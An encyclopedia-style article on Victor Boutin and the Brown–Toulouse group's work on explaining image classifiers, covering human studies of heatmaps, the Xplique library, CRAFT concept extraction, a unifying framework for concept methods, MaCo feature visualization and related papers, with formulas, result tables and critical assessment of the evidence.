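# Victor Boutin and the Brown–Toulouse research on explaining vision models with concepts

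## The research group and its tests of heatmaps, 2021–2022

Victor Boutin is a researcher in artificial intelligence and computational neuroscience at the CNRS, the French national research organisation. He works in Toulouse at CerCo, a laboratory that studies the brain and cognition. Some of his published work is on explainability, the search for methods that reveal why a neural network gives its answers. He did this work with a group around Thomas Serre, a professor at Brown University in the United States, and Thomas Fel, who wrote his doctorate under Serre on explaining image models. Since about 2021, members of the group have built such methods and tested some of them on people. They came to argue that the most common kind of explanation, the heatmap, shows where in an image the network's evidence is but not what that evidence is. They propose explaining decisions through "concepts",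 patterns inside the network that a person can recognise.

### Boutin, the group and its backers

Boutin trained in modeling the brain's visual system. He was a doctoral student at Aix-Marseille University from December 2016 to February 2020, according to *Victor Boutin*, a page on the website of his supervisor, Laurent Perrinet. His doctoral project began as a plan for a drone that a rescuer could steer with gestures. Its main papers deal with sparse coding, which represents an image with as few active elements as possible from a learned set, and predictive coding, a theory in which higher layers of the visual system predict the activity of lower ones and learn from the errors. Sparse coding is closely related to the mathematics behind the group's later concept methods, so his doctorate is more relevant to them than its subject suggests.

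Boutin then worked as a postdoc with Serre, at ANITI in Toulouse in 2021 and at Brown in 2022, and spent another postdoctoral year at CerCo in 2023. By April 2025 he held a permanent CNRS post, according to the bulletin of the French AI association, AFIA (2025), which lists him in CerCo's NeuroAI team and in Serre's group at ANITI. His personal page still describes him as a consultant, but its newest paper dates from 2022, so the page probably predates the CNRS post. His own research is somewhat removed from explainability. He aims to learn how people generalise from few examples by comparing them with generative models, according to the abstract of his seminar talk, CONECT's *Reverse Engineering Human Generalization using Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

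ANITI, the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute, is one of four interdisciplinary AI institutes in a French national programme, and Serre holds one of its chairs. The group's links to industry came through DEEL (Dependable Explainable Learning), a project in which companies and universities in France and Quebec develop AI for critical systems that must be certified. DEEL started in France in September 2018 and later became part of ANITI, according to IRT Saint Exupéry's *DEEL project*. Fel was also affiliated with the research division of SNCF, the French railway company.

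The two works from these years that matter most for heatmaps are *Xplique* (Fel, Hervier and colleagues, 2022), which presented a software library of explanation methods, and *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), which measured whether heatmaps help people understand a model. Boutin co-wrote neither. CRAFT, the group's 2022 method for extracting concepts, is also not listed among his papers in two indexes of computer science publications, ML Anthology's *Boutin, Victor* and dblp's *Victor Boutin*. (The dblp list also includes papers on 5G networks that appear to be by a namesake.) In both indexes, his explainability papers begin in 2023, with two conference papers that have Fel as first author. His colleagues therefore made the case against heatmaps before he joined the work.

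### One photograph, explained two ways

A network might wrongly label a photograph of a husky in snow as "wolf". The network receives the photograph as a grid of numbers, with one set for each pixel. Each layer computes new numbers from the ones it receives, and these new numbers are the layer's activations for that photograph. The last layer produces a score for each possible label, and in this case "wolf" scores highest.

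An attribution method scores each pixel or region by its influence on that result. Occlusion, one of the simplest, covers a small patch of the photograph, records how far the "wolf" score falls, then moves the patch and repeats. A heatmap shows these scores in colour over the photograph. If the "wolf" score falls sharply when the patch covers snow but hardly changes when it covers the dog's face, the heatmap highlights the snow, and a user can see that the network relied on the background to classify the animal.

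A concept-based explanation starts from the activations instead. If a layer computes a thousand numbers, its activations for one photograph are a point in a space of a thousand dimensions. A concept is a direction in that space that is meant to correspond to something a person can recognise. Photographs with a lot of snow might lie far along one direction, and those with pointed ears far along another. The explanation of the husky photograph would be that the network detected both snow and pointed ears, and that snow contributed most to "wolf". A network can detect a concept without relying on it, so a useful explanation has to include both which concepts were detected and how much each contributed to the output.

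Either kind of explanation can look convincing and be wrong. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. Researchers often measure a heatmap's faithfulness with a test called Deletion, in which a program blanks out pixels, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and tracks the score of the predicted label. The faster the score falls, the more faithful the heatmap. The test takes little compute and needs no human participants, which helps explain its popularity. A known flaw is that the result depends on what fills the blanks, which gives an advantage to attribution methods that use the same filler in their own calculations.

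### The Xplique library

By 2022 there were many attribution methods, and their results often disagreed. Xplique provided a common interface to them, so that a user could run several on the same model and score the results. Fel and colleagues reimplemented more than fourteen of them, for images, tables and time series, along with the usual metrics. A second module does feature visualization, which generates an image that activates a chosen neuron, channel or direction as strongly as possible. A third handles concepts, though in 2022 the user still had to supply them. The user collects pictures with and without stripes, for example, and the software finds the direction in activation space that separates the two sets. TCAV then estimates how much a class depends on that direction. Users can also combine the modules to visualize a concept or locate it in a photograph.

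The short workshop paper presents a tool but reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence that any of the methods work. It has fifteen authors, but Fel began the library as a side project, and Lucas Hervier and Antonin Poché of the DEEL team later helped to extend it. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Xplique*, a copy of the project's own description, the library now includes CRAFT, which extracts concepts without hand-picked examples, and a module that explains a decision by retrieving similar or contrasting cases from a dataset. It also includes MaCo, a feature visualization method from one of the two 2023 papers with which Boutin joined this line of work. ANITI (2024) announced support for object detection, segmentation and models written in PyTorch, the main rival to TensorFlow, the framework for which Fel first wrote the library.

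In his thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), Fel reported that Xplique had more than 500 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub and implemented more than 50 papers. Development seems to have slowed. The package index Libraries.io, under *Xplique*, lists 24 releases between June 2021 and October 2024. An undated project profile, SourcePulse's *xplique by deel-ai*, shows 695 stars, a last code change nine months earlier, and no new issues or proposed changes in the previous month. The developers also warn that some methods may fail with version 3 of Keras, a component of recent TensorFlow releases, and recommend TensorFlow 2.15 or older. People still use the library. Version 25.12 of KAA, an explainability tool, includes an Xplique plug-in, according to PyPI's *KAA-XAI*. But KAA's code is held by IRT Saint Exupéry, the Toulouse research institute behind DEEL, so the plug-in is weak evidence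 that outsiders have adopted Xplique.

### Do heatmaps help people predict a model?

Julien Colin, Fel, Rémi Cadène and Serre tested directly whether people learn anything from heatmaps, which a library can't determine by measuring how faithful the heatmaps are. They assumed that a person who understands a model can predict its answers on new images, including its wrong answers. An explanation is useful to the extent that it makes people better at this.

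Colin and colleagues gathered data from 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They excluded anyone who failed a practice round, a quiz on the instructions or attention checks, and analysed the data from the about 720 remaining participants. Each participant worked on one pair of classes under one condition. In each of three sessions, the participant studied five images with the network's answer for each, then guessed its answers on seven new ones. Six groups also saw heatmaps while studying, with a different attribution method for each group. A baseline group saw no heatmaps, and a control group saw maps that marked the visually striking parts of an image regardless of the network, in case any colourful overlay makes people pay more attention.

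While guessing, participants did not see heatmaps, which can give away the network's answer without teaching anything about how the network works. The last five training images stayed on the screen so that the task would not become a memory test. For the two animal pairs, the researchers chose images so that the network was wrong on half of them. A participant who always named the right animal would therefore match the network only half the time.

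They defined the usefulness of a method after *K* training images as a ratio:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\left(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\right)}{P\left(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\right)}$$

Here *f(x)* is the network's answer on a new image *x*, ψ^(K) is the guess of a person who studied *K* images with explanations, and ψ^(0) is the guess of a person who studied the same images without them. A ratio of 1 means the explanations gave no gain. For example, after ten images of huskies and wolves, people who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps matched the network on 85.7% of test images, while the baseline group matched it on 66.2%, a ratio of about 1.29. The overall utility score is the area under the curve of these ratios, in effect their average over the three sessions.

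The three pairs represented three uses of explanations. The first was detecting a bias, with a network that told huskies from wolves by the snow or grass behind them. The second was discovering an expert's strategy, with a network that sorted leaves from two plant families. Shape alone does not separate these families, so the network had to use the veins or the leaf margin. The third was understanding errors, with a standard network, ResNet50, that often confuses kit foxes with red foxes.

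| What participants saw in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Uninformative map (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

On the task with huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin. Gains were smaller on the task with leaves, where only Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients beat it significantly. Saliency, which scores each pixel by how sensitive the output is to a small change in it, tied for last on huskies and wolves but tied for first on leaves. The researchers suspect that its speckled maps suit fine details such as leaf veins but break up broad regions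 such as snow. SmoothGrad, which averages such maps over noisy copies of the image, was the only method with a significant gain on both tasks, and the researchers judged it the most useful overall.

None of the heatmaps helped participants with the foxes. With about 30 people per condition, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but the scores, which ranged from 0.90 to 1.00, do not suggest one. Colin and colleagues also concluded from the control group that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the control group's score of 1.02 on the leaves does not fit that claim.

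### Where, but not what

Colin and colleagues found no evidence in the fox results that heatmaps failed there because they were unfaithful to the network. They compared usefulness with scores on Deletion, a faithfulness metric, across methods and tasks. The relation was weak and, if anything, negative, and some of the least useful methods on huskies and leaves were among the best on Deletion. The researchers tentatively suggest that faithfulness gets in the way of usefulness, but six methods and one main metric are too few to show this. The results do show that a good Deletion score does not guarantee a useful heatmap, although the field had ranked its methods largely by such scores.

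Heatmap complexity was little better as an explanation. The researchers measured it by the compressed file size of each map and found that simpler maps went with higher utility on images of huskies and wolves, but the fox maps were not unusually complex.

Their third candidate was the resemblance between the classes. They took the regions that each heatmap marked as decisive and compared them between the two classes with a standard measure of perceptual similarity. The more alike the regions looked, the less the heatmaps helped, and on the foxes similarity was high for every method. A user can learn from a heatmap that the ears matter, but not whether the network responds to their being pointed or round, or to a narrow or broad base. This hardly matters when the background is enough to identify the animal, because anyone can see that the marked region is snow. With two kinds of fox, however,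 the classification may depend entirely on the shape of the ear. Fel was still making this argument in a 2025 award lecture, summarised in the blog post *Rethinking deep vision interpretability*, where he presented concepts as the way to show what the network responds to in a marked region.

The argument is plausible, but the study supports it only with a correlation across three datasets, which differ in more than similarity. The networks were not all the same, and participants knew more about foxes than about leaf margins. The fox pair is a particular problem because the researchers chose two animals that the network often confuses. Such animals tend to look alike, but the network may also have no clear rule for telling them apart, in which case no kind of explanation would help much.

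The choice of participants also limits the result. They were lay people who earned $1.40 for five to eight minutes' work and saw a total of fifteen training images. An engineer who spends a week with a model might learn more from the same heatmaps, and Colin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores expertise. A more direct test of their explanation would be to tell people what the network detects in those ears and muzzles, then see whether they predict its answers on the same foxes more accurately.

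## CRAFT and a general framework for concept explanations, 2022–2023

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) soon ran such a test in *CRAFT*, trying their new way of extracting concepts on the same three tasks, including the foxes. Boutin did not co-author *CRAFT*, but he co-authored a 2023 paper that put it and competing methods into one mathematical framework.

### How CRAFT works

The paper opens with a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet50 labelled "shovel". A heatmap highlights the middle of the picture but does little to explain the label. CRAFT traced the label mostly to two concepts. One responded to dirt, which is common in photographs of shovels, and the other to ski pants, which people often wear while shovelling snow. Serre said in Brown University's *New tool explains how AI ‘sees’ images* (2023) that the network's training images had probably never included an astronaut's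 trousers. CRAFT produces directions and example images but no words, so "ski pants" is a person's interpretation of what the examples have in common.

Earlier methods had solved parts of the problem. TCAV (2018) measures how important a concept is, but the user has to supply the concepts. ACE (2019) finds concepts automatically by cutting the images of a class into segments and grouping those with similar activations, so each segment can belong to only one concept. ICE (2021) uses NMF, which lets several concepts share an image, but it can treat grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts.

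To explain "shovel", CRAFT first gathers all the images that the network labels "shovel", including the wrongly labeled ones, because leaving those out would hide the network's mistakes. It then takes crops of these images and enlarges each to full size. Many networks already see crops during training, whereas ACE fills the area around each segment with a constant value, which can distort the activations. CRAFT records the activations for every crop at a late layer and averages them over all positions in the crop, so the location of something like grass within the crop no longer matters.

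The next step is NMF. If *A* is a table with one row of activations per crop, CRAFT looks for two smaller tables without negative numbers whose product comes close to it:

$$A \approx UW^{\top}, \qquad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0$$

Each column of *W* is a concept, and each row of *U* gives the amount of each concept in one crop. Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts per class. Since neither matrix can contain negative values, the activations for a crop are a sum of parts, such as a lot of dirt plus some trousers. To find out what a concept stands for, the user looks at the crops that contain the most of it.

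Some concepts remain unclear because late layers pull all images of a class together, which can merge features that were separate earlier in the network. To split such a concept into sub-concepts, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and repeats the factorization on their activations at an earlier layer.

CRAFT then ranks the concepts by importance. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations from the altered amounts, and runs the rest of the network on them to get a class score *Y*. After many repetitions, it computes the total Sobol index of each concept *i*:

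$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\left[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}\left(Y \mid M_{\sim i}\right)\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Here *M*ᵢ is the random multiplier for concept *i*, and *M*₋ᵢ (written with a tilde in the formula) stands for all the others. The numerator is the average variance that remains when only concept *i* varies. The index is the share of the variance in the score that involves the concept, alone or in interaction with others. In a test on 100,000 images, removing concepts in the order given by this index lowered the class score faster than removing them in the order given by TCAV.

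Finally, CRAFT maps each concept back to the pixels. Gradient-based attribution methods rely on how the amount of a concept changes when a pixel changes, but NMF finds these amounts by a search rather than a formula. Fel and colleagues used implicit differentiation, which derives the gradient from the mathematical conditions that hold at the end of the search. The user gets a separate heatmap for each concept, such as one for the dirt and one for the trousers.

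### Did concepts help people?

The researchers repeated the utility study with new participants, who saw explanations from ACE, CRAFT, or CRAFT without its heatmaps. A score of 1 again means no gain.

| What participants saw in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best heatmap method on that task | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
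| CRAFT, concepts and their heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

On huskies and wolves, people who had studied CRAFT's explanations matched the network's answer on 91% to 97% of test images, depending on the session, compared with 78% to 86% for Grad-CAM. Most of this large gain seems to come from showing people both what the network detected and where, because people shown concepts alone scored only slightly higher than those shown Grad-CAM. On the leaves, CRAFT's lead over the best heatmaps is about one percentage point, which is negligible with around 30 people per group. The heatmap scores also come from the 2021 study, so the researchers did not assign people at random to heatmaps or concepts.

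CRAFT showed no benefit on the fox task, which had motivated the turn to concepts. Participants who saw its explanations matched the network's answer on about 52% of images, little better than guessing, compared with about 60% for people who saw no explanations. The CRAFT group had only 22 people, so its lower score could be chance. CRAFT's biggest gain came on huskies and wolves, where heatmaps already worked well. The fox task is the best direct test so far of the argument that people need to know what the network detects, and the result did not support it. The argument could still be right, because CRAFT's concepts may have been too coarse to capture the shape of an ear.

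A separate experiment tested whether the concepts look coherent to people. The participants were 37 lay people and 36 people who worked in machine learning, the latter recruited through the researchers' own laboratories and companies. Each participant saw sets of five image crops from one class, four of which shared a concept, and had to pick the one that didn't, which random guessing would get right 20% of the time.

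| | Experts | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Found the intruder among crops of a concept | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Found the intruder among crops of a sub-concept | 74.8% | 67.0% |
| Preferred the sub-concept as the better match for a crop | 76.1% | 75.0% |

Both groups did far better than chance, so the concepts are not arbitrary collections of crops. Splitting them into sub-concepts helped a little, though the improvement in finding intruders was statistically significant only for lay people (p = 0.043, against 0.18 for experts). In the last test, participants saw a crop and chose between the sub-concept and the broader concept it came from. They preferred the sub-concept, which is partly to be expected because a narrower group of images will usually resemble its members more closely. None of these tests measures whether people can predict the network's answers.

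Fel later applied CRAFT to a network that classifies railway signals, as he described in *Sparks of Explainability*. The most important concept for the white signal seemed to be a distortion at the edges of the image rather than the signal itself. Heatmaps had already made him suspect that the network relied on the edges, and from the concept he could guess what it was responding to there. This use is more realistic than sorting wolves from huskies, but Fel's evidence was his own inspection of example images. A stronger test would be to remove the distortion and see whether the network's answers change.

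### One equation for the existing methods

Boutin's main contribution to this line of work is *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023), published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. He and Fel are equal first authors, so its ideas can't be credited to either alone. In his thesis acknowledgements, Fel thanks a "Victor", presumably Boutin, for contributing to the last stage of the thesis.

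The paper divides every concept method into two steps, which are extracting the concepts and scoring their importance. The first step is always a form of dictionary learning:

$$A \approx UV^{\top}, \qquad (U^\star, V^\star) = \arg\min_{U,V} \left\lVert A - UV^{\top} \right\rVert_F^2$$

The dictionary *V* corresponds to CRAFT's *W*, and *U* again holds the amount of each concept in each image. The second expression means that the method picks the *U* and *V* that minimize the squared reconstruction error. The methods differ in the constraint they place on *U* and *V*.

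| Technique | Constraint | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| K-means (ACE) | Each row of *U* contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros | Each image or segment has exactly one concept |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | *V*ᵀ*V* = *I* | Concepts are at right angles, and amounts can be negative |
| NMF (CRAFT, ICE) | *U* ≥ 0 and *V* ≥ 0 | Concepts can only add up |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | *U* = ψ(*A*), with few non-zero entries | A neural network ψ computes the amounts |

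Unlike K-means, PCA can describe an image as a mixture of concepts, and no other method reconstructs the activations more accurately with the same number of concepts. But PCA finds directions in which images differ, so it may miss a dog's head that appears in every photograph of the class. It can also produce negative activations in layers where the network has only positive ones.

Fel and colleagues compared three of the techniques on ten ImageNet classes and three networks. They measured sparsity as the share of concept amounts that are zero. To measure stability, they extracted concepts from different subsets of the images, matched the concepts across subsets and measured how much their directions differed, so a lower score is better.

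| Measure | Network | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (lower is better) | EfficientNetV2 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| | ResNet50 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| | MobileNetV2 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Sparsity (higher is better) | EfficientNetV2 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| | ResNet50 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| | MobileNetV2 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Stability (lower is better) | EfficientNetV2 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
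| | ResNet50 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| | MobileNetV2 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

NMF came second on all three measures. The researchers chose it as a compromise because it reconstructs activations almost as well as PCA but is much sparser and more stable. They also argued, based on earlier human studies and example images, that people find its additive parts easier to interpret. The choice is reasonable, but someone who cared most about getting the same concepts every time would choose K-means. The comparison left out SAEs, so it could not have revealed the instability that later studies found in them.

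### Importance as attribution

The second step scores how much each concept contributes to the label. Fel and colleagues pointed out that existing attribution methods could do this, since they can score things other than pixels. If *u* is the list of concept amounts for one image and *g* is the rest of the network, the class score is *y* = *g*(*uV*ᵀ), and any attribution method can score the entries of *u*. TCAV uses the plain gradient, and CRAFT uses the Sobol index, which was already an attribution method for pixels. The researchers adapted seven other methods.

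The choice of method matters even in a very simple case. At the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores, the rest of the network is linear. Each concept has a fixed effect on the class score per unit, and its contribution is that effect times its amount. Suppose an image contains two concepts in amounts (4, 1), with effects on the class of (1, 2). Leaving aside the constant term, the score is

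$$y = 4 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 = 6$$

The plain gradient measures how much the score rises for one more unit of each concept. Here it is (1, 2), so it ranks the second concept first. Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the amount of each concept in the image, which gives (4, 2) and ranks the first concept first. Deletion confirms that the first concept matters more, since removing it lowers the score from 6 to 2, while removing the second lowers it only to 4. The plain gradient gets the order wrong because it ignores how much of each concept the image contains.

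The paper's theorems generalise this. At the penultimate layer, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE (which averages the score over many random maskings) all rank concepts by their contributions, so they get the best possible results on three faithfulness metrics. The concept versions of Deletion and Insertion remove or add concepts in order of importance. Because the contributions add up, taking the largest first always changes the score fastest. The third metric, μFidelity, removes random sets of concepts and measures how well their importance scores correlate with the fall in the class score, and the correlation is perfect for these four methods.

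The list does not include CRAFT's Sobol index. In the example, the index gives 0.8 and 0.2, which is the right order. But in a linear layer it depends on the square of each contribution, so a concept that strongly lowers a class's score can rank above one that raises it.

The theorems are correct, but they depend on the layer being linear and don't extend to the earlier layers from which CRAFT takes its sub-concepts. In the researchers' tests on a ResNet50, importance scores were generally less faithful in earlier layers. The scores also explain the network's output on the reconstructed activations, which for NMF on that network had a relative error of 0.57, so much of the original activations is missing. The theorems also concern only faithfulness metrics, which predicted usefulness poorly in the 2021 study.

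### Lemons and the Lens website

Sobol indices had ranked concepts for a whole class. Attribution gives each image its own importance scores, which helps explain why the network got a particular image wrong. Fel and colleagues used these scores to draw a "strategic cluster graph", a two-dimensional map on which each point is an image of the class, coloured by its most important concept. Images lie close together if similar concepts drove their classification. The researchers also computed how often each concept is the most important one (its prevalence) and how often the network is right in those cases (its reliability).

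For lemons, the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. Another concept, "pile of round, yellow objects", was much less reliable. When it was the most important, the network was right only 40% of the time. The graph also helps to explain false positives. The network labelled an orange as a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof because it was shaped like a lemon wedge. A low reliability score is a useful warning, but it does not prove that the concept caused the errors, because pictures of piled fruit may be harder to classify for other reasons.

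The group published such results for a ResNet50, covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes, on a public website called Lens. According to Serre Lab's *LENS Project*, users can browse the ten most important concepts for each class, each shown with a percentage. These percentages rely on the same linear relation as the theorems. According to *LENS Method*, a concept marked 30% supplies 30% of the summed class scores over all images that the network assigned to the class.

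The site makes some shortcuts easy to spot. For the tench, a freshwater fish, the fish's torso accounts for 60%, but Serre told Brown University that another concept is the face of a white man, because many photographs online show anglers holding their catch. The main concept for soccer balls is players on a field. The Carney Institute for Brain Science (2024), Serre's institute at Brown, gives the example of a network that looks for flower petals to identify a bee. It names Fel as the site's lead designer. Boutin is listed as a contributor to the 2023 framework and to MaCo, which generates the synthetic picture of each concept on the site.

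## Boutin's other work with the group: heatmaps, synthetic images and human vision, 2022–2026

The group kept working on heatmaps after it took up concepts, and Boutin contributed to some of that work alongside his own research. ML Anthology lists four papers with him as first author. All four are about generative models, and the three from 2022 to 2024 compare models with people on drawing tasks.

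### Pictures made to excite a concept

The synthetic pictures on the Lens website come from MaCo, which Fel, Boissin and colleagues presented in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023). Boutin is one of the paper's five equal first authors.

The basic technique, which is older, starts from noise. A program computes how each pixel should change to make a chosen unit of the network respond more strongly, adjusts the pixels slightly and repeats. Without restrictions, this produces specks that strongly activate the unit but mean nothing to a person. In 2017, Chris Olah and colleagues got better pictures by adjusting frequencies instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, from low frequencies (broad areas of light and dark) to high ones (fine detail). Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Olah's method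 boosts the low frequencies, but the high ones still dominate on large modern networks.

MaCo fixes the magnitudes at their average over natural photographs and changes only the phases:

$$\varphi^\star = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(\tau\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\right)\right)\right], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|\,\right]$$

Here *r* holds the average magnitudes, φ holds the phases, and 𝓕⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. 𝓛 measures how strongly the chosen unit responds or, for a concept, how well the activations match its direction. τ stands for random cropping and added noise, which keep the program from finding an image that works only if no pixel changes. The researchers chose to vary the phase because people recognise objects mainly by phase.

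To test the method, they made pictures for 500 ImageNet classes and ran them through six other networks. When the pictures came from a ResNet, the other networks classified them as the intended class 82% to 97% of the time, compared with 20% to 64% for Olah's method. When they came from a vision transformer (ViT), a newer type of network, the rates were 48% to 84% for the new method and 25% to 62% for Olah's.

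They also analysed data from 174 people, who saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and had to choose the copy to which the network would respond more strongly. The odds of a right answer were 2 to 2.5 times higher for people who had MaCo's pictures than for people who had none. MaCo also beat Olah's method. Their figures imply that Olah's method raised the odds by about 1.3 times, a gain too small to be statistically significant in this study. The researchers' conclusion that it does not help people with deeper models is therefore too strong.

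The experiment used only whole classes, such as peacock and broccoli. Someone who recognised a peacock in the synthetic picture just had to choose the photograph in which the peacock was less hidden, so the word "peacock" might have helped as much as the picture did. The concepts on Lens have no such names, and the researchers did not test whether MaCo helps people understand them. They also did not compare MaCo with real photographs, although they acknowledge earlier findings that real examples are more useful than synthetic ones.

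When the researchers left out the cropping and noise, the class score rose from about 5 to 12, but the pictures looked less natural. A network that relies on an unnatural mix of frequencies would be especially hard to diagnose with MaCo, because the fixed magnitudes rule out such a mix.

### Filtering noise out of heatmaps

*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023), on which Boutin is third of six authors, argues that high frequencies also cause problems in heatmaps. Gradient methods are faster than methods that cover parts of the image, which have to run the network many times. For 100 images, Saliency, a gradient method, took 0.78 seconds, and RISE, which covers parts of the image, took 626 seconds. But the slower methods tend to score higher on faithfulness.

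The researchers traced part of this gap to max-pooling, a step in which a network shrinks a grid of numbers by keeping only the largest in each small block. The gradient calculation then assigns the block's whole influence to the position of that largest number, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. An untrained network showed the same pattern, and replacing max-pooling with averaging reduced it. The noise therefore comes largely from the network's design rather than its training.

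Their remedy, FORGrad, removes all frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient. For each method and network, they chose the cut-off that gave the highest faithfulness on 1,280 images and tested it on 1,280 others. They measured faithfulness as the Insertion score minus the Deletion score, both computed on pixels.

| Method | ResNet50, original | ResNet50, filtered | ViT, original | ViT, filtered |
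|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| SquareGrad | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| RISE (no filter) | 0.41 | – | 0.18 | – |

On ResNet50, filtered SmoothGrad scored close to RISE and took 48 seconds, compared with 626 for RISE. Filtering did not improve VarGrad or SquareGrad, and most gains were smaller on the ViT, which has no max-pooling. Scores on μFidelity barely changed. The researchers attribute this to a bias in the metric, on which random speckles scored 0.31 and random smooth blobs 0.14.

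The size of the improvement also depends on the filler. When Muzellec and colleagues filled the blanks with random noise instead of a constant value, SmoothGrad's gain on ResNet50 fell from 0.14 to 0.03, while Saliency's stayed at about 0.1. FORGrad takes little compute and improves some methods, but the evidence doesn't support the paper's claim that it consistently improves all of them. Nobody tested whether the filtered heatmaps help people.

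### Cutting heatmaps into objects

Boutin returned to heatmaps as last author of *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models* (Durrieu, Muller and colleagues, 2026). The study was inspired by GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a street photograph was taken. The researchers trained a ResNet50 on 100,000 photographs from France, India and Japan. The model predicted the correct country for 86.3% of the 600 photographs they used to test their explanations.

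Players look for things like road markings and signs, but a heatmap often highlights a blurred area that covers several objects. The researchers therefore used a segmentation model to divide each image into object-like pieces. They ranked the pieces by their overlap with the hottest part of the heatmap, their average heat and the heat at their centre, and drew a slightly padded rectangle around each of the top-ranked pieces.

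In the deletion test they covered these rectangles, and in the insertion test they covered everything else. As a baseline, they repeated both tests with random rectangles of similar size and coverage, ten times per image. With all four heatmap methods and all three segmentation models, covering the selected rectangles reduced accuracy more than covering random ones, and leaving only the selected rectangles visible preserved more accuracy than leaving only random ones. The researchers show the size of these differences only in graphs.

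This is a weak baseline, since a random rectangle may contain only sky or tarmac. Randomly chosen objects would be a better one, because they would show whether the heatmap adds anything to the segmentation. The comparison between segmentation models is also hard to interpret, because the best one, SAM3, produced far more pieces and so covered more of each image. The pieces included vehicles, walls and street signs, which are easier to discuss than a blurry area of a heatmap, but a box around a sign still shows only where the evidence is. The researchers left tests with people for future work.

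### Comparing heatmaps with human clicks

The case for concepts is based on the assumption that heatmaps reveal too little. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel also considered whether heatmaps gave poor results in difficult cases because the models reason too differently from people. Fel, Felipe and colleagues pursued this possibility, without Boutin, in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022).

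They used data from ClickMe, an online game in which a person marks the parts of a photograph that seem most useful for recognising the object. The game reveals those parts to a neural network, which tries to name the object. Averaged over players, the marks form a human importance map, and the dataset has such maps for 196,499 ImageNet images. To score a model, the researchers compared these maps with the model's own heatmaps:

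$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{0.66}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho(h_i, m_i)$$

Here *h*ᵢ is the human map for image *i*, *m*ᵢ is the model's heatmap, and ρ is Spearman's correlation, which compares how the two maps rank the pixels. The researchers divided by 0.66 because that was the correlation between the maps from two random halves of the players. A score of 100% means the model's heatmaps match the human maps as well as the maps from the two halves match each other.

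None of the 84 networks came close; the best, DenseNet121, scored 38%, a raw correlation of about 0.25. Among the most accurate networks, alignment fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, had an alignment score of only 22%. Only half the networks beat a control that used the average click map for every photograph. That map mostly marks the centre of the image.

The researchers then trained four networks to match both the human maps and the labels, a method they called harmonization. A ViT's alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy rose too. Its better ClickMe score is not very surprising, since they had trained it on ClickMe maps. More convincing evidence came from a separate experiment in which people and networks had to detect animals in partly hidden photographs. The harmonized ViT's accuracy changed with the visible share of the image much as people's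 did, although the researchers had not trained it to do this.

A heatmap that matches human clicks is evidence of a human-like model only if the heatmap is faithful. The 2022 study used plain gradients because they were easy to compute in the same way for all 84 networks. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, the same kind of heatmap had a faithfulness score of −0.01 on a ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt's low alignment may therefore reflect its heatmaps more than how it recognises objects.

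A heatmap that aligns poorly with human clicks can also be useful. For the network that told wolves from huskies by the snow, a faithful heatmap would highlight the snow, which is what a user needs to see. A heatmap centred on the animal's face would score better on ClickMe but hide the network's reliance on snow.

### Boutin's studies of drawing

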